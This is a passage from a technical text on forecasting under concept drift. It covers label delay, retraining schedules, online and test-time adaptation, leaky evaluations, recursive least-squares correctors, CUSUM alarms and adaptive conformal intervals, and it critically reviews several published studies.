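In the running example, the first window that lies wholly after the turn ends at step 96, so its pair is complete at step 120. Every pair completed after the turn but before step 120 straddles the turn. In the first 24 of these, the window contains only the climb and is followed by one or more falls. A network trained hard on these pairs might learn that steady climbs end in falls, although that happened only once in this record. The next 95 pairs are more useful because the turn is inside the window, so they show how the series continues after a turn.

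Many systems wait longer than H steps. *Training on the Future* (Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini, 2026) points out that metering, verification and data processing all delay when an observation can be used for training.

### Retraining on a schedule

The most straightforward update is to retrain the whole network at fixed intervals, either on the full record or on recent data only.

Retraining on the full record only partly corrects the model when the same inputs lead to different outcomes in the old and new data. Suppose a building used 50 units of heat on each freezing day before the landlord insulated it, and 30 afterwards. If the record holds 270 old freezing days and 30 new ones, the prediction with the lowest squared error is 48, so retraining reduces the error from 20 units to 18. Training on the 30 new days alone would correct the prediction for freezing days, but the network would learn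 nothing about mild ones.

Dilution matters less in the running example, because falling windows look different from rising ones and a flexible network can learn a continuation for each. The problem is that the recent data lack variety. Steps 1 to 240 give 121 training pairs, all from the same fall, so a network trained only on them has no example of a climb or a turn.

The best interval between retrainings depends on how often the process changes. Suppose a break occurs once every N steps, an outdated model adds E to the error at each step, and each retraining costs C in the same units. With retraining every R steps, a break at a random moment leaves the model outdated for R / 2 steps on average. The average cost per step is then

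E × R / (2N) + C / R,

which is smallest when

R = √(2 × C × N / E).

With N = 5,000, E = 9 and C = 100, the best interval is about 333 steps, or two weeks of hourly data. If breaks were a hundred times rarer, the best interval would be ten times longer. The formula optimistically assumes that the first retraining after a break repairs the model completely, but a network retrained before step 120 after the break has no complete training pair from the new regime.

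Soriano and colleagues found that updates made practically no difference on standard benchmarks, which is consistent with this explanation because their diagnostics rarely detected a changed rule there. If the rule hasn't changed, E is close to zero and frequent retraining only adds cost.

Retraining can also make a model worse. Fentazi and colleagues trained PatchTST on the same data with two training recipes, their own and the one that came with the published methods they were testing. On the Electricity dataset, the frozen network's mean squared error on later data was 119.6 with one recipe and 4.76 with the other. On ETTm1, which holds electrical transformer loads and temperatures recorded every 15 minutes, the recipe that did worse on Electricity did better, with an error of 1.14 against 1.52. The 25-fold difference on Electricity was larger than any gain from updating in their study.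 It is therefore worth comparing the new model with the old one before switching if the training settings have changed along with the data.

### Small updates at every step

Online learning updates the weights whenever a new pair is complete, instead of retraining the network occasionally. The algorithm measures the network's error on that pair and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A setting called the learning rate controls the size of the move.

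Choosing a learning rate involves the same compromise as choosing a window length. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Concept Shift in Online Time Series Forecasting*, explain that a large rate lets the network adapt quickly but makes it too sensitive to noise, while a small one keeps long-run accuracy but slows the response to a break.

Two methods from 2023 are designed to ease this compromise. FSNet tracks the gradients of earlier updates, meaning the directions in which the errors pushed the weights, and uses them to calculate extra adjustments. It also has a memory for recurring patterns. OneNet combines two forecasters, one that models patterns over time and one that models relations between variables, and adjusts how much each contributes to the forecast according to recent errors.

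D3A, a method from Zhang and colleagues, combines small updates with occasional refits of the whole network. It does a full refit when recent errors rise well above their average (the next section covers such alarms) or when a fixed number of steps has passed. Recent data alone would be too scarce for a full refit and could make the network forget older patterns, so D3A also trains on historical data. It adds random noise to the historical inputs to reduce the gap between the old and new distributions. The researchers justify this step mathematically for linear models.

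In tests that respected the label delay, D3A reduced mean squared error by 32 percent for a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which applies the same small filters along the whole series. The reductions were 33.1 percent for FSNet and 22.2 percent for OneNet. These figures combine the effects of alarms, scheduled refits and added noise, so an owner can't use them to decide how often to retrain.

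### Tests that trained on the future

Many earlier tests of online learning left out the label delay. After each forecast, the network trained on all H true values, then moved forward one step and forecast again. With H = 24, only one of those values would have been available in practice. The other 23 were among the 24 values the network had to predict next, so it had already trained on most of its next target.

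A simple corrector on the running example shows how much this can overstate a method's accuracy. The forecaster adds 24 times the least-squares slope of the window to the last observation, and the corrector subtracts the latest available error at lead 24. In a proper test, that error comes from the forecast made 24 steps earlier, whereas a leaky test uses the error from the forecast made one step earlier. Positive numbers in the table mean the forecast was too high.

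| Forecast origin | Miss without corrector | Miss with corrector, proper test | Miss with corrector, leaky test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 48 | 2 |
| 24 | 40.5 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| 48 | 24 | −16.5 | −0.8 |
| 72 | 7.5 | −16.5 | −0.6 |
| 96 | 0 | −7.5 | 0 |
| 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the leaky test, the corrector appears to predict the turn because it already has the value at step 23 when it forecasts from origin 0, before the series has fallen at all.

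In the proper test, the corrector can't reduce the forecast error at the turn. At steps 24 and 48 it helps, although its forecasts are now too low. By step 72 it makes the forecasts worse, because its feedback arrives late and it is correcting an error from a day earlier that has since mostly disappeared.

Zhao and Shen (2025), in *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting*, measured the effect on real networks. They updated each network one gradient step at a time, using either the latest pair that would be complete in practice or the leaky pair from one step earlier. Across three networks, five datasets and three horizons, the error averaged 107 percent higher with the proper delay. The mean squared errors on ETTh2, the hourly transformer dataset, were as follows:

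| Network | 24 hours, leaky | 24 hours, proper | 96 hours, leaky | 96 hours, proper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneNet | 0.53 | 2.97 | 0.99 | 8.26 |
| FSNet | 0.69 | 3.08 | 1.09 | 6.21 |
| PatchTST | 1.66 | 2.09 | 4.37 | 5.77 |

The leak made OneNet and FSNet, two models designed for online learning, look far better than PatchTST. They did worse than PatchTST in the test without the leak.

Zhao and Shen attribute the gap to concept drift between the latest complete pair and the current forecast, but that is probably only part of the explanation. The leaky pair contains most of the values the network is about to forecast, so it would reduce the measured error even if the process never changed.

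Zhao and Shen's method, Proceed, tries to get around the delay by reacting to inputs. It compares the current input window with the data from the latest updates, estimates how far conditions have moved, and rescales the network's weights to match before forecasting. It learns which rescaling suits which movement by training on historical data in shuffled order, which creates many artificial changes. They report that it reduced the underlying networks' average error by 21.9 percent and did 10.9 percent better than existing online methods.

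Proceed adjusts the model only in response to a change in the inputs. In the earlier heat-pump example, the inputs look normal until autumn, so nothing triggers an adjustment before then. Even in autumn, the method can only make adjustments like those it learned from past data.

Other researchers have also corrected the leak. The D3A tests included delayed feedback, and according to Fentazi and colleagues, OneNet's appendix had already shown that methods' performance collapsed when feedback was delayed.

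### A corrector with a fading memory

Test-time adaptation usually leaves the main network frozen and trains a small corrector on its errors. The corrector has few weights, so it needs less data than a full network. One of the oldest ways to train it is recursive least squares (RLS), which updates a linear formula after every outcome without storing old data.

The corrected forecast is wᵀx, the sum of several inputs x multiplied by weights w. Fentazi and colleagues use four inputs for each variable and lead: the frozen network's forecast, a constant 1, the last observation, and the value from one seasonal cycle earlier. They subtract the average of the past day from the last two. The weights start at 1, 0, 0 and 0, which leaves the frozen forecast unchanged. When the true value y arrives, the update is

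g = P x / (λ + xᵀ P x)

w ← w + g × (y − wᵀx)

P ← (P − g xᵀ P) / λ.

The difference y − wᵀx is the corrector's latest error, and the gain g determines how much each weight changes in response. The matrix P measures how uncertain the weights are given past data. Each new outcome reduces P, so later errors change the weights less.

The forgetting factor λ, a number just below 1, counteracts this. Dividing by λ enlarges P a little at each step, which keeps the weights movable. It is equivalent to giving the latest squared error a weight of 1 in the fit, the one before it λ, the one before that λ², and so on. These weights add up to

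1 / (1 − λ),

which is the corrector's effective memory: about 100 steps for λ = 0.99 and 1,000 for λ = 0.999.

Suppose the corrector can only add a constant and has been running for a long time when the frozen network's forecasts suddenly become 10 units too low. After n more checked forecasts, the correction is 10 × (1 − λⁿ).

| Checked forecasts since the change | Correction with λ = 0.99 | Correction with λ = 0.999 |
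|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 6.3 |

The shorter memory adapts faster but passes on more noise. If the network's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 10, the correction fluctuates by about 0.7 units with λ = 0.99 and 0.2 with λ = 0.999. But the errors of overlapping 24-step forecasts are strongly correlated, so the real fluctuations would be larger.

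A constant correction also has to be relearned each time the trend turns. For example, a frozen network that always adds 24 to the last value needs no correction during the climb and a correction of −48 during the descent. A corrector can distinguish the two cases if it receives the difference between the last value and the average of the past 24 values, which is 11.5 during the climb and −11.5 during the descent. It can then learn both corrections and retain them. On ETTm1, correcting PatchTST with only a scale and a constant reduced the frozen network's mean squared error from 1.14 to 1.13. Adding two inputs of this kind reduced it to 0.65.

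Forgetting can make RLS unstable when an input barely changes for a long time, because the data provide no information about the input's weight while the division by λ keeps enlarging P. At λ = 0.99, 1,000 uninformative steps can multiply part of P by more than 20,000, and the next small movement of that input then causes an enormous change in the weight. Engineers prevent this by limiting the size of P. On the Electricity dataset, an RLS corrector for a linear network had a mean squared error of about 6 with the limit and 53 million without it.

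### Choosing a corrector by recent success

The best forgetting factor varies between datasets and over time. One option is to run several correctors at once and use whichever has done best so far, but this can be less accurate than making no correction if feedback arrives late.

Suppose one corrector suits rising trends and another suits falling ones, the trend reverses every 24 steps, and feedback also takes 24 steps to arrive. A rule that chooses a corrector based on the latest results would then choose the wrong one every time. If each trend lasted longer, the rule would still use the wrong corrector for up to 24 steps after each reversal.

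Fentazi and colleagues tested this with six RLS correctors, whose forgetting factors ranged from 0.99 to 1, and the uncorrected forecast as a seventh option. One rule used the forecast from the option with the lowest total error so far, and the other took the median of the seven forecasts, which needs no feedback. The table gives the mean squared errors for a linear network, with leaky feedback arriving after one step and proper feedback after 24.

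| Method | ETTh2, leaky | ETTh2, proper | Weather, leaky | Weather, proper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Best option so far | 0.93 | 2.75 | 0.62 | 10.52 |
| Median | 1.01 | 1.17 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

With properly delayed feedback, selecting the option with the best past record gave roughly twice the frozen network's error on ETTh2 and more than seven times its error on Weather. The delay harms both the fast correctors and the choice between them. On Weather, it raised the error of the λ = 0.99 corrector from 0.79 to 12.5 even when that corrector was used alone. A selector that picks such a corrector for its past record makes large errors when the corrector fails.

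Selection worked better on Electricity, where the fastest corrector was best throughout. There, it beat the median by 10 percent.

Fentazi and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that learned mixtures suffer from the same problem as selection. Their study included a corrector modelled on ELF, a method published in 2025. The corrector fits a new linear forecaster to recent outcomes and averages it with the frozen network, giving more weight to whichever has had smaller errors. This average also depends on late feedback, but it was among the most accurate methods tested. Averaging two steady forecasters seems much safer than switching between fast ones.

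### An audit of four published methods

The study mainly aimed to test four published methods of test-time adaptation under realistic delays. All four learn by gradient steps. TAFAS adds small trainable modules before and after the frozen network, and PETSA has a similar design with fewer weights. COSA corrects only the output, using a short record of recent conditions. DynaTTA changes the input side by an amount that depends on how unusual the incoming data look.

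Fentazi and colleagues ran the methods' released code, modified to enforce the delay, on a frozen PatchTST with 96 inputs and 24 leads, as in the running example. They used the first 25 percent of each dataset for training, the next 5 percent for validation and the last 70 percent as a simulated deployment. Their own corrector, the RLS-Bank, is the median of the seven RLS options. The mean squared errors below are for the shortest possible delay, 24 steps.

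| Method | ETTm1 | ETTh2 | Weather | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 1.524 | 1.373 | 0.655 | 4.755 | 0.413 |
| TAFAS | 1.403 | 1.386 | 0.656 | 4.807 | 0.412 |
| COSA | 1.024 | 1.734 | 0.648 | 5.525 | 0.412 |
| PETSA | 1.502 | 1.441 | 0.787 | 6.622 | 0.460 |
| DynaTTA | 0.617 | 1.488 | 0.697 | 5.456 | Not run |
| RLS-Bank | 0.661 | 1.508 | 0.624 | 4.758 | 0.410 |
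| ELF-style average | 0.562 | 1.065 | 0.610 | Not run | Not run |
| Last value repeated | 1.801 | 1.120 | 1.043 | 71.84 | 2.574 |
| Previous day's values repeated | 0.963 | 1.484 | 1.768 | 6.456 | 0.783 |

On ETTm1, all four published methods improved on the frozen network. DynaTTA reduced the error by 60 percent, COSA by a third, and PETSA by only about 1.5 percent. PETSA's gain was statistically significant for just one of the three trained networks. The correctors had more room to help here because the frozen network was poor. Repeating the previous day's values gave a much lower error than the frozen network did.

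On the other four datasets, the largest statistically significant gain by any published method was half a percent, from TAFAS on Traffic. When the researchers added 24 steps to the delay, that gain became a loss. At the shortest delay, all four methods were significantly worse than the frozen network on Electricity. PETSA's error was 39 percent higher than the frozen network's on Electricity, 20 percent higher on Weather and 11 percent higher on Traffic.

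Longer delays reduced accuracy most on ETTh2. With a delay of 96 steps, COSA's error rose to 2.13 and the RLS-Bank's to 1.75, compared with 1.37 for the frozen network. DynaTTA and PETSA also did significantly worse than the frozen network. The ELF-style average's error was close to the frozen network's because its weighting shifted back to the frozen forecast as its own forecaster got worse.

Some of this harm depended on the settings. The numbers for COSA come from the default settings in the released code. With the settings in the accompanying scripts, COSA was almost exactly as accurate as the frozen network on ETTh2 at every delay, but it was less accurate on ETTm1 than with the defaults. To choose the right settings, an owner would have to know which kind of data was coming.

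More information did not always reduce error. The four methods can legitimately learn from the first few actual values in a forecast period before the rest arrive. But adding 24 steps to the delay on ETTm1 stopped COSA from making these early updates, and its error fell from 1.02 to 0.90.

Fentazi and colleagues report that leaky tests inflate the apparent gain by up to 110 percent, but this figure measures the change in error, and it comes from simple correctors, not the four published methods. One such corrector added a moving average of recent errors to a PatchTST forecast on ETTh2. Its mean squared error was 0.63 in the leaky test and 1.32 in the proper one, which is 110 percent higher. Without correction, the frozen network had an error of 6.80, so the leak enlarged the gain by only about 13 percent. With a linear network, the same corrector appeared to reduce the error from 1.29 to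 0.78 in the leaky test, but raised it to 1.42 in the proper one.

The researchers have an interest in the comparison because the RLS-Bank is their own method, but they do report its failures, including the harm on ETTh2 and its losses to the ELF-style average on both transformer datasets. DynaTTA also beat it on ETTm1 at the shortest delay, although each DynaTTA update took about 2,500 times as long. The slower updates matter for thousands of fast-moving series but hardly for one hourly forecast, since each still took less than a fifth of a second.

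The audit covers one deep network and one horizon, with only one trained copy of the network each for Weather, Electricity and Traffic. Its scores are averages over the whole deployment period, so a method could recover faster after breaks and still look no better than the frozen network. The frozen network was never retrained, so the results don't show how the correctors compare with periodic retraining.

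### Regimes that return

A network that keeps updating can lose what it learned about an earlier regime, then have to learn it again when that regime returns. *Continuous Evolution Pool* (CEP; Zhan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by keeping a separate forecaster for each regime. CEP labels each forecaster with the mean and standard deviation of the windows it has handled, and sends each new window to the forecaster with the closest label. If the window's mean is more than three standard deviations from that label's mean, CEP copies the forecaster and trains the copy on the new regime. It deletes forecasters that stay idle for too long.

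The researchers tested CEP on eight single series with horizons of 30 and 60 steps, and each forecast period ended before the next began. On daily exchange rates, a TCN with CEP had a mean squared error of 0.412, compared with 0.542 for the plain TCN, 1.130 for OneNet and 3.486 for FSNet.

Late feedback, which Zhan and colleagues blame for FSNet's poor result, can't be the only cause. In their one-step test on the same series, feedback arrived before the next forecast, yet FSNet's error was 1.175, about 36 times the plain TCN's 0.033.

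The gain from CEP was usually much smaller. It averaged 3.5 percent across seven networks and eight series, with no gain on Traffic. For exchange rates, the choice of network mattered more than CEP did. SegRNN, a recurrent network, had an error of 0.295 without CEP and 0.294 with it. Chronos-2 had an error of 0.298 with no updates to its weights.

CEP's labels also don't reliably show the direction of a trend. In the running example, the window at the turn has a mean of 52.5, and the all-falling window 96 steps later has a mean of 51.5 and the same standard deviation. CEP would assign the climb and the descent to the same regime and the same forecaster.

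### Updates that need no outcomes

A method that could update a network from its inputs alone would not have to wait for outcomes. Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series*, tried two such methods on daily data for two American share funds, SPY and QQQ, and the euro–dollar exchange rate, to predict whether each price would rise or fall the next day.

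The simpler method replaced the averages stored in the network's batch normalisation layers during training with averages from recent windows. These layers use the averages to rescale numbers inside the network, whereas RevIN rescales the input window itself. The other method used gradient steps to adjust the layers' scales and shifts, rewarding predictions that were confident and stayed the same when the researchers slightly altered the input.

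Neither method uses feedback on whether its predictions were right. Rewarding confidence could even strengthen the network's tendency to extrapolate an old trend, if the network is confident that the trend will continue.

The results on markets were mixed. The table gives the share of days from 2020 to 2025 on which each version predicted the right direction.

| Method | SPY | QQQ | Euro–dollar |
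|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 50.4% | 50.3% | 51.6% |
| Refreshed averages | 49.8% | 52.5% | 52.0% |
| Gradient steps | 51.2% | 46.3% | 51.6% |

With roughly 1,500 trading days, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The four-point loss on QQQ is the only change that is large compared with that error.

Wu and colleagues recommend refreshing the averages as a safe default, but their evidence is inconsistent. They write that the refresh improved accuracy on SPY, but their numbers show a small decline. They also label the exchange rate result an improvement, although the sign of their significance test indicates that the refresh made predictions worse. On artificial data with a sudden change in seasonal pattern, the errors remained very large even after the refresh.

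### French electricity demand in the 2020 lockdown

Updating a model is easier to justify after a large, lasting break. Electricity use in France changed abruptly in spring 2020, when the government closed non-essential businesses and ordered people to stay at home. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) explains that the usual models, which relied on calendar and weather data, failed to capture the break. This was concept shift, because the same temperature on a working Tuesday no longer implied the same demand. The errors made it harder to schedule power generation and raised costs for producers and grid operators.

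The researchers started from generalized additive models, which add up a separate smooth curve for each input, such as temperature or time of day. They made these models adaptive in two ways. One was fine-tuning, which continues training the model on new data. The other was a Kalman filter, which treats the model's coefficients as slowly changing and revises them after each observation.

A Kalman filter is closely related to recursive least squares (RLS), and both keep a matrix that measures how uncertain each coefficient is. RLS with forgetting divides the whole matrix by the forgetting factor λ at each step. The Kalman filter instead adds variance, and the user can choose how much to add for each coefficient, so some can change faster than others. If a lockdown mainly affects working days, for instance, the coefficients for working days can adapt quickly while the response to temperature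 stays almost fixed.

Obst and colleagues found that the adaptive models had much lower errors than the traditional ones during the lockdown. The comparison favoured adaptation because the break was large and persistent, and because short-term forecasts can soon be checked against actual values. Conditions were different in most of the audit's benchmarks, where the frozen network was often still adequate.

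They also used data from Italy, which had locked down about a week earlier, to anticipate how demand would change in France. This gave the models information about demand under lockdown before much French data was available. The approach depends on finding a comparable place that has already gone through the same change.

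## Detecting a change and hedging against it

The French lockdown was obvious without a statistical test, but most breaks come unannounced, and the first bad forecasts look like chance errors. A model's owner can set an alarm that goes off when large errors have lasted too long to be chance, or use methods that lose less accuracy when a break goes unnoticed.

### The cumulative-sum alarm

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) comes from industrial quality control. The owner divides each forecast error by its usual standard deviation, starts a total S at zero, and updates it after every error:

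S ← max(0, S + error − k).

The alarm sounds when the total S exceeds a threshold. Subtracting the allowance k keeps ordinary errors from adding up. The floor at zero keeps a long calm stretch from making the total negative, which would delay a later alarm. A second total, with the signs reversed, catches errors in the other direction.

With k = 0.5 and a threshold of 5, errors of 1.2, −0.3, 1.8, 0.9, 2.0, 1.6 and 1.4 give running totals of 0.7, 0, 1.3, 1.7, 3.2, 4.3 and 5.2. The seventh error triggers the alarm, although no single error is unusual.

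The usual choice for k is half the shift that the owner wants to find, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. The software company SAS publishes average waiting times for alarms in one direction:

| k | Threshold | Steps between false alarms | Delay for a shift of 0.25 SD | 0.5 SD | 1 SD | 2 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 335 | 77 | 27 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 931 | 142 | 38 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
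| 0.25 | 8 | 737 | 84 | 29 | 11.4 | 5.2 |

In the middle row, a shift of one standard deviation adds 1 to S at each step and the allowance subtracts 0.5, so S takes about ten steps to reach 5. A shift of 0.5 only offsets the allowance, so S reaches 5 only after a run of chance errors. A smaller allowance detects small shifts sooner but takes slightly longer to detect large ones.

With alarms in both directions, the middle setting gives a false alarm every 465 steps on average, or about every 19 days with hourly data. That is tolerable for one series. A company with a thousand hourly series would get about two false alarms an hour, so it would need a higher threshold and would detect real breaks later.

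The owner can also start S at half the threshold, for example after a retraining that may not have worked. SigmaXL, another software company, calculates that this head start cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 steps to 6.4, while the average time between false alarms falls only to 430 steps.

### Why small changes of slope come to light late

A change of slope causes only tiny errors at first. In the running example, the noise has a standard deviation of 10. If a forecaster adds 24 times the window's fitted slope to the last observation, its errors at lead 24 have a standard deviation of about 14 in calm periods, because both the last observation and the outcome contain noise.

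The forecast for step 1 after the turn, made 23 steps before it, is 2 units too high. The error then grows by 2 units per step until it reaches 48. Without noise, S passes 5 at step 12. The fitted slope doesn't reach zero until step 48, so this alarm would be well worth having.

Suppose the slope only drops from 1 to 0.8. The error at lead 24 then peaks at 4.8 units, or 0.34 standard deviations, which is less than the allowance. It shrinks as the window fills with new values and is gone after 120 steps, so the alarm may never sound. If the stale slope is in the weights instead, the error stays at 4.8 units, and the table suggests the alarm would take between 38 and 142 steps.

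The choice of lead also matters. At lead 1, even the full turn from +1 to −1 causes an error of only 2 units, about 0.14 standard deviations, so S would hardly change.

Published waiting times also rest on assumptions that forecast errors often violate. The software in Knoth's *Package 'spc'* (2024) calculates them for independent, normally distributed data, with a separate calculation for a mean that drifts. But errors of overlapping forecasts can be strongly correlated, and then several large errors in a row are common even when nothing has changed. Running the alarm on the network's own past errors from a calm period is therefore a better way to set the threshold.

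An alarm also doesn't identify what changed. Noisier data can set it off, and so can a faulty gauge.

### Hedges that need no alarm

Econometricians have long used forecasting methods that recover from a break without having to detect it. Michael Clements and David Hendry recommended adding the latest forecast error to the next forecasts, a method they called intercept correction. Suppose the series has shifted by δ and the model's forecasts haven't adjusted. With independent noise of variance σ², the average squared error is δ² + σ² without the correction and 2σ² with it, because the latest error contains noise of its own. The correction helps if the shift is larger than the noise's standard deviation, but when there has been no shift, it doubles the average squared error of a perfect model.

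In the running example, a least-squares line through the window is 27 units above the series 24 steps after the turn. Subtracting 27 reduces the miss at lead 24 from 67.5 units to 40.5. The remaining error comes from the stale slope, which the correction doesn't change. Averaging the last four errors instead of using only the latest would leave a miss of about 43 but halve the added noise, which seems worth the slightly larger miss. On real data, correcting for recent errors helped improve the Google Flu Trends estimates.

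Clements and Hendry's other remedy is a differenced model, which predicts changes rather than levels. Such a model has no long-run level to return to, so it avoids the hedgehog pattern of the American GDP forecasts. The simplest version predicts no change and repeats the last value, which did well on exchange rates 96 days ahead in the tests by Zeng and colleagues. To follow trends, the forecaster can assume that the series will change by the same amount over the next 24 steps as it did over the last 24. The forecast for 24 steps ahead is then twice the latest value minus the value 24 steps earlier. It is completely right again 24 steps after the turn, but doubling the latest value also doubles its noise.

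Damping a trend is a milder hedge. With the earlier damping factor of 0.98, it costs 5.2 units at lead 24 during the climb, and at the turn it reduces the miss from 48 units to 42.8. If a share p of the forecasts precede a turn, damping lowers the average squared error when

p > 5.2 / 96,

or when more than about one forecast in 19 does. That is a high rate for full reversals. Damping's good record in practice probably owes more to trends that fade than to trends that reverse.

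Hashem Pesaran and several co-authors proposed averaging forecasts from several window lengths when nobody can date a series' breaks reliably. Every window gets the same weight, so the method doesn't need the probabilities used in the Bayesian average over break dates. It also avoids choosing forecasts by their recent accuracy, which failed badly when feedback was delayed.

The table compares the methods on the running example at lead 24. The three windows have 24, 48 and 96 values. All the methods except the plain fitted line start from the last observation. The noise column shows how much the forecast fluctuates when the readings contain noise of standard deviation 10.

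| Method | Miss during the climb | Noise in the forecast | Miss at the turn | After 12 steps | After 24 steps | After 48 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line fitted to 96 values | 0 | 3 | 48 | 64 | 67.5 | 48 |
| Same line, corrected by latest error | 0 | 10 | 48 | 46 | 40.5 | 24 |
| Corrected and damped | 5 | 10 | 43 | 41 | 37 | 24 |
| Average of three windows | 0 | 11 | 48 | 37 | 21.5 | 8 |
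| Last 24-step change repeated | 0 | 22 | 48 | 24 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging over windows looks like the best tradeoff here. Compared with the corrected line, it adds about 25 to the mean squared error in calm periods but cuts the total squared error after each turn by about 43,000. It therefore lowers the overall error if turns of this size come more often than once every 1,700 steps, or ten weeks of hourly data. Repeating the last change cuts the total by about 64,000 per turn but adds nearly 400 to the mean squared error in calm periods, so turns would have to come more often than once every 160 steps for it to lower the overall error.

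With a tenth of the noise, these limits would be a hundred times longer, and repeating the last change would be worthwhile even if turns were almost two years apart.

### Intervals that widen after misses

Another hedge adjusts the range around the forecast and leaves the forecast itself unchanged. Conformal prediction builds this range from past errors. If 90 percent of recent errors were smaller than 15 units, the 90 percent interval is the forecast plus or minus 15. The method assumes that the next error comes from the same distribution as past errors, which may not hold after a break.

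Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the interval respond to its own failures. If α is the share of outcomes that the user will accept outside the interval, say 0.1, the method keeps a working value αₜ and updates it after each outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. The next interval is wide enough to have covered a share 1 − αₜ₊₁ of the past errors. With the step size γ = 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the interval, and a hit raises αₜ by 0.0005, which narrows it. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss, which matches the target of 90 percent coverage.

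The guarantee needs no assumption about the data. After T forecasts that start from αₜ = 0.1, the share of misses differs from 0.1 by at most

(0.9 + γ) / (T × γ).

With γ = 0.005, this is 181 / T. After 1,000 forecasts, the miss rate could still be as high as 28 percent, but after 10,000 it is within 1.8 percentage points of the target.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the usual one because it holds only on average over the whole stream. Even an absurd method can meet it by returning an infinitely wide interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time.

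The guarantee therefore doesn't protect the forecasts just after a break. If every outcome after the break fell outside the interval and the pool of past errors stayed the same, αₜ would drop below zero after 23 misses, and the method would then return an unbounded interval. In practice, the large new errors soon enter the pool and widen the interval earlier. With a step size of 0.05, αₜ would drop below zero after only three misses, but the intervals would also vary more in width during calm periods.

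Delayed feedback adds to the problem. Gibbs and Candès assume that each outcome arrives before the next forecast and leave delayed outcomes as an open question. In the running example, the forecaster issues another 23 intervals before the owner can check the first lead-24 interval.

The update also doesn't move the central forecast. At the turn, the forecast for step 24 is 124 and the outcome is 76, so a symmetric interval that contains 76 has to reach up to 172. That interval correctly shows how wrong the forecast may be, but it doesn't help a planner decide whether to order more or less.

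Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of share prices, using a standard volatility model refitted every day to the last 1,250 trading days. With a fixed α, coverage strayed far from 90 percent, and it collapsed for the American mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive version, coverage stayed close to 90 percent. The main text shows four shares on which the fixed version clearly failed, but the adaptive version also did well on the other eight.

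Each coverage figure is an average over 500 trading days, so these results don't show what happened in the first days of a crisis. Ten misses in a row would lower the average by only two percentage points. Even with the adaptive update, coverage swung much further from the target when the researchers used raw errors instead of errors relative to the predicted volatility.

### What history alone cannot reveal

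All these hedges react after the break. *Position*, the 2026 paper that calls universal forecasting models a category error, argues that models given only past values must fail when an outside intervention causes the shift. It cites a limit on accuracy that it calls the Autoregressive Blindness Bound.

The bound comes from Xu, Wang and Xu (2024), in *Intervention-Aware Forecasting*. In its simplest form, the next value is

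a × (last value) + b × u,

where u is an outside intervention. If u is independent of the history, no forecast based on the history can have an error variance below b² times the variance of u. Suppose a shop runs a promotion on one day in ten, chosen at random, and each promotion adds 60 sales. The best forecast from past sales adds 6 to every day, and its typical error is at least 18 sales. Telling the forecaster the dates removes this error completely. If several independent interventions affect sales, knowing one of them removes its share.

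The mathematics is correct for this case, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that promotions are independent of past sales. If the shop runs promotions when sales have been weak, past sales help predict the promotions. For non-linear systems, the published formula uses the slope of the response to u and can overstate the limit when the response levels off, for instance because the shop runs out of stock.

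More importantly for stale trends, the bound applies to the error when an unexpected change first occurs, not to errors made after the data reflect it. A rival gym that opens in March affects membership every month from then on, so by June the history contains plenty of evidence of the change. A model that still forecasts growth in June is making an avoidable error.

*Position* also describes history-only models as confidently wrong. The bound doesn't imply this, because the best forecast under it is an average over all the possible interventions, and a model that outputs probabilities can assign some probability to a break. The overconfidence must come from the training or the design. *Position* answers the objection that its bound is a tautology by arguing that the bound refutes the common hope that enough data could replace knowledge of a unique shock. That seems right, but the claim is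 modest, and the paper supports its larger claims with theory and earlier studies rather than new experiments.

It proposes that tests report the time to recovery, the number of steps until the error first returns to its pre-break average. Taken literally, this definition counts a forecaster as recovered even if its error reaches that level only briefly and by chance. The delayed corrector in the previous section would count as recovered by about 21 steps after the turn, when its error passed through zero, although its forecasts then became much too low.

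### Adding outside information

Xu and colleagues list three kinds of outside information available at forecast time: known facts such as holidays, expert predictions such as weather reports, and events that the user controls or wants to explore. They built a network that takes short texts as input alongside the series and tested it on weather-station measurements. For 96-step forecasts, its mean squared error was 0.182, compared with 0.248 for the best model that used only past values. Without the texts, the same network's error was 0.249, so the gain came from the added information rather than the network's design.

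The texts described the weather during the forecast period, so in practice the gain would depend on the accuracy of the available weather forecasts. For electricity use, where the texts gave little more than the type of day and public holidays, the error fell only from 0.130 to 0.124. For the number of people playing each of 90 online games, update notes and other descriptions reduced the error by 12.6 percent on average compared with PatchTST.

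Other researchers have had less success with text. *TimeWorld* (2026) reports that existing forecasters that combine text and numbers, even after training on the dataset in question, consistently did worse than pretrained models that were given only the history. Text apparently helps only if the model can translate it into a numerical forecast.

Numerical inputs, or covariates, avoid the problem of interpreting text but raise another one. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated series from data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. Each history contains several events in which known inputs changed and the series responded. The models receive the future values of those inputs and must forecast the response to one more event. The score is the percentage improvement over a forecast that repeats the last value.

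The models scored between 48 and 85 percent when the new event repeated an earlier one, but only between −7 and 50 percent when it took the inputs outside the range seen in the history. Linear regression fell from 49 percent to −7 percent, which is worse than repeating the last value. Including more past events in the history helped, but the models' scores still differed widely.

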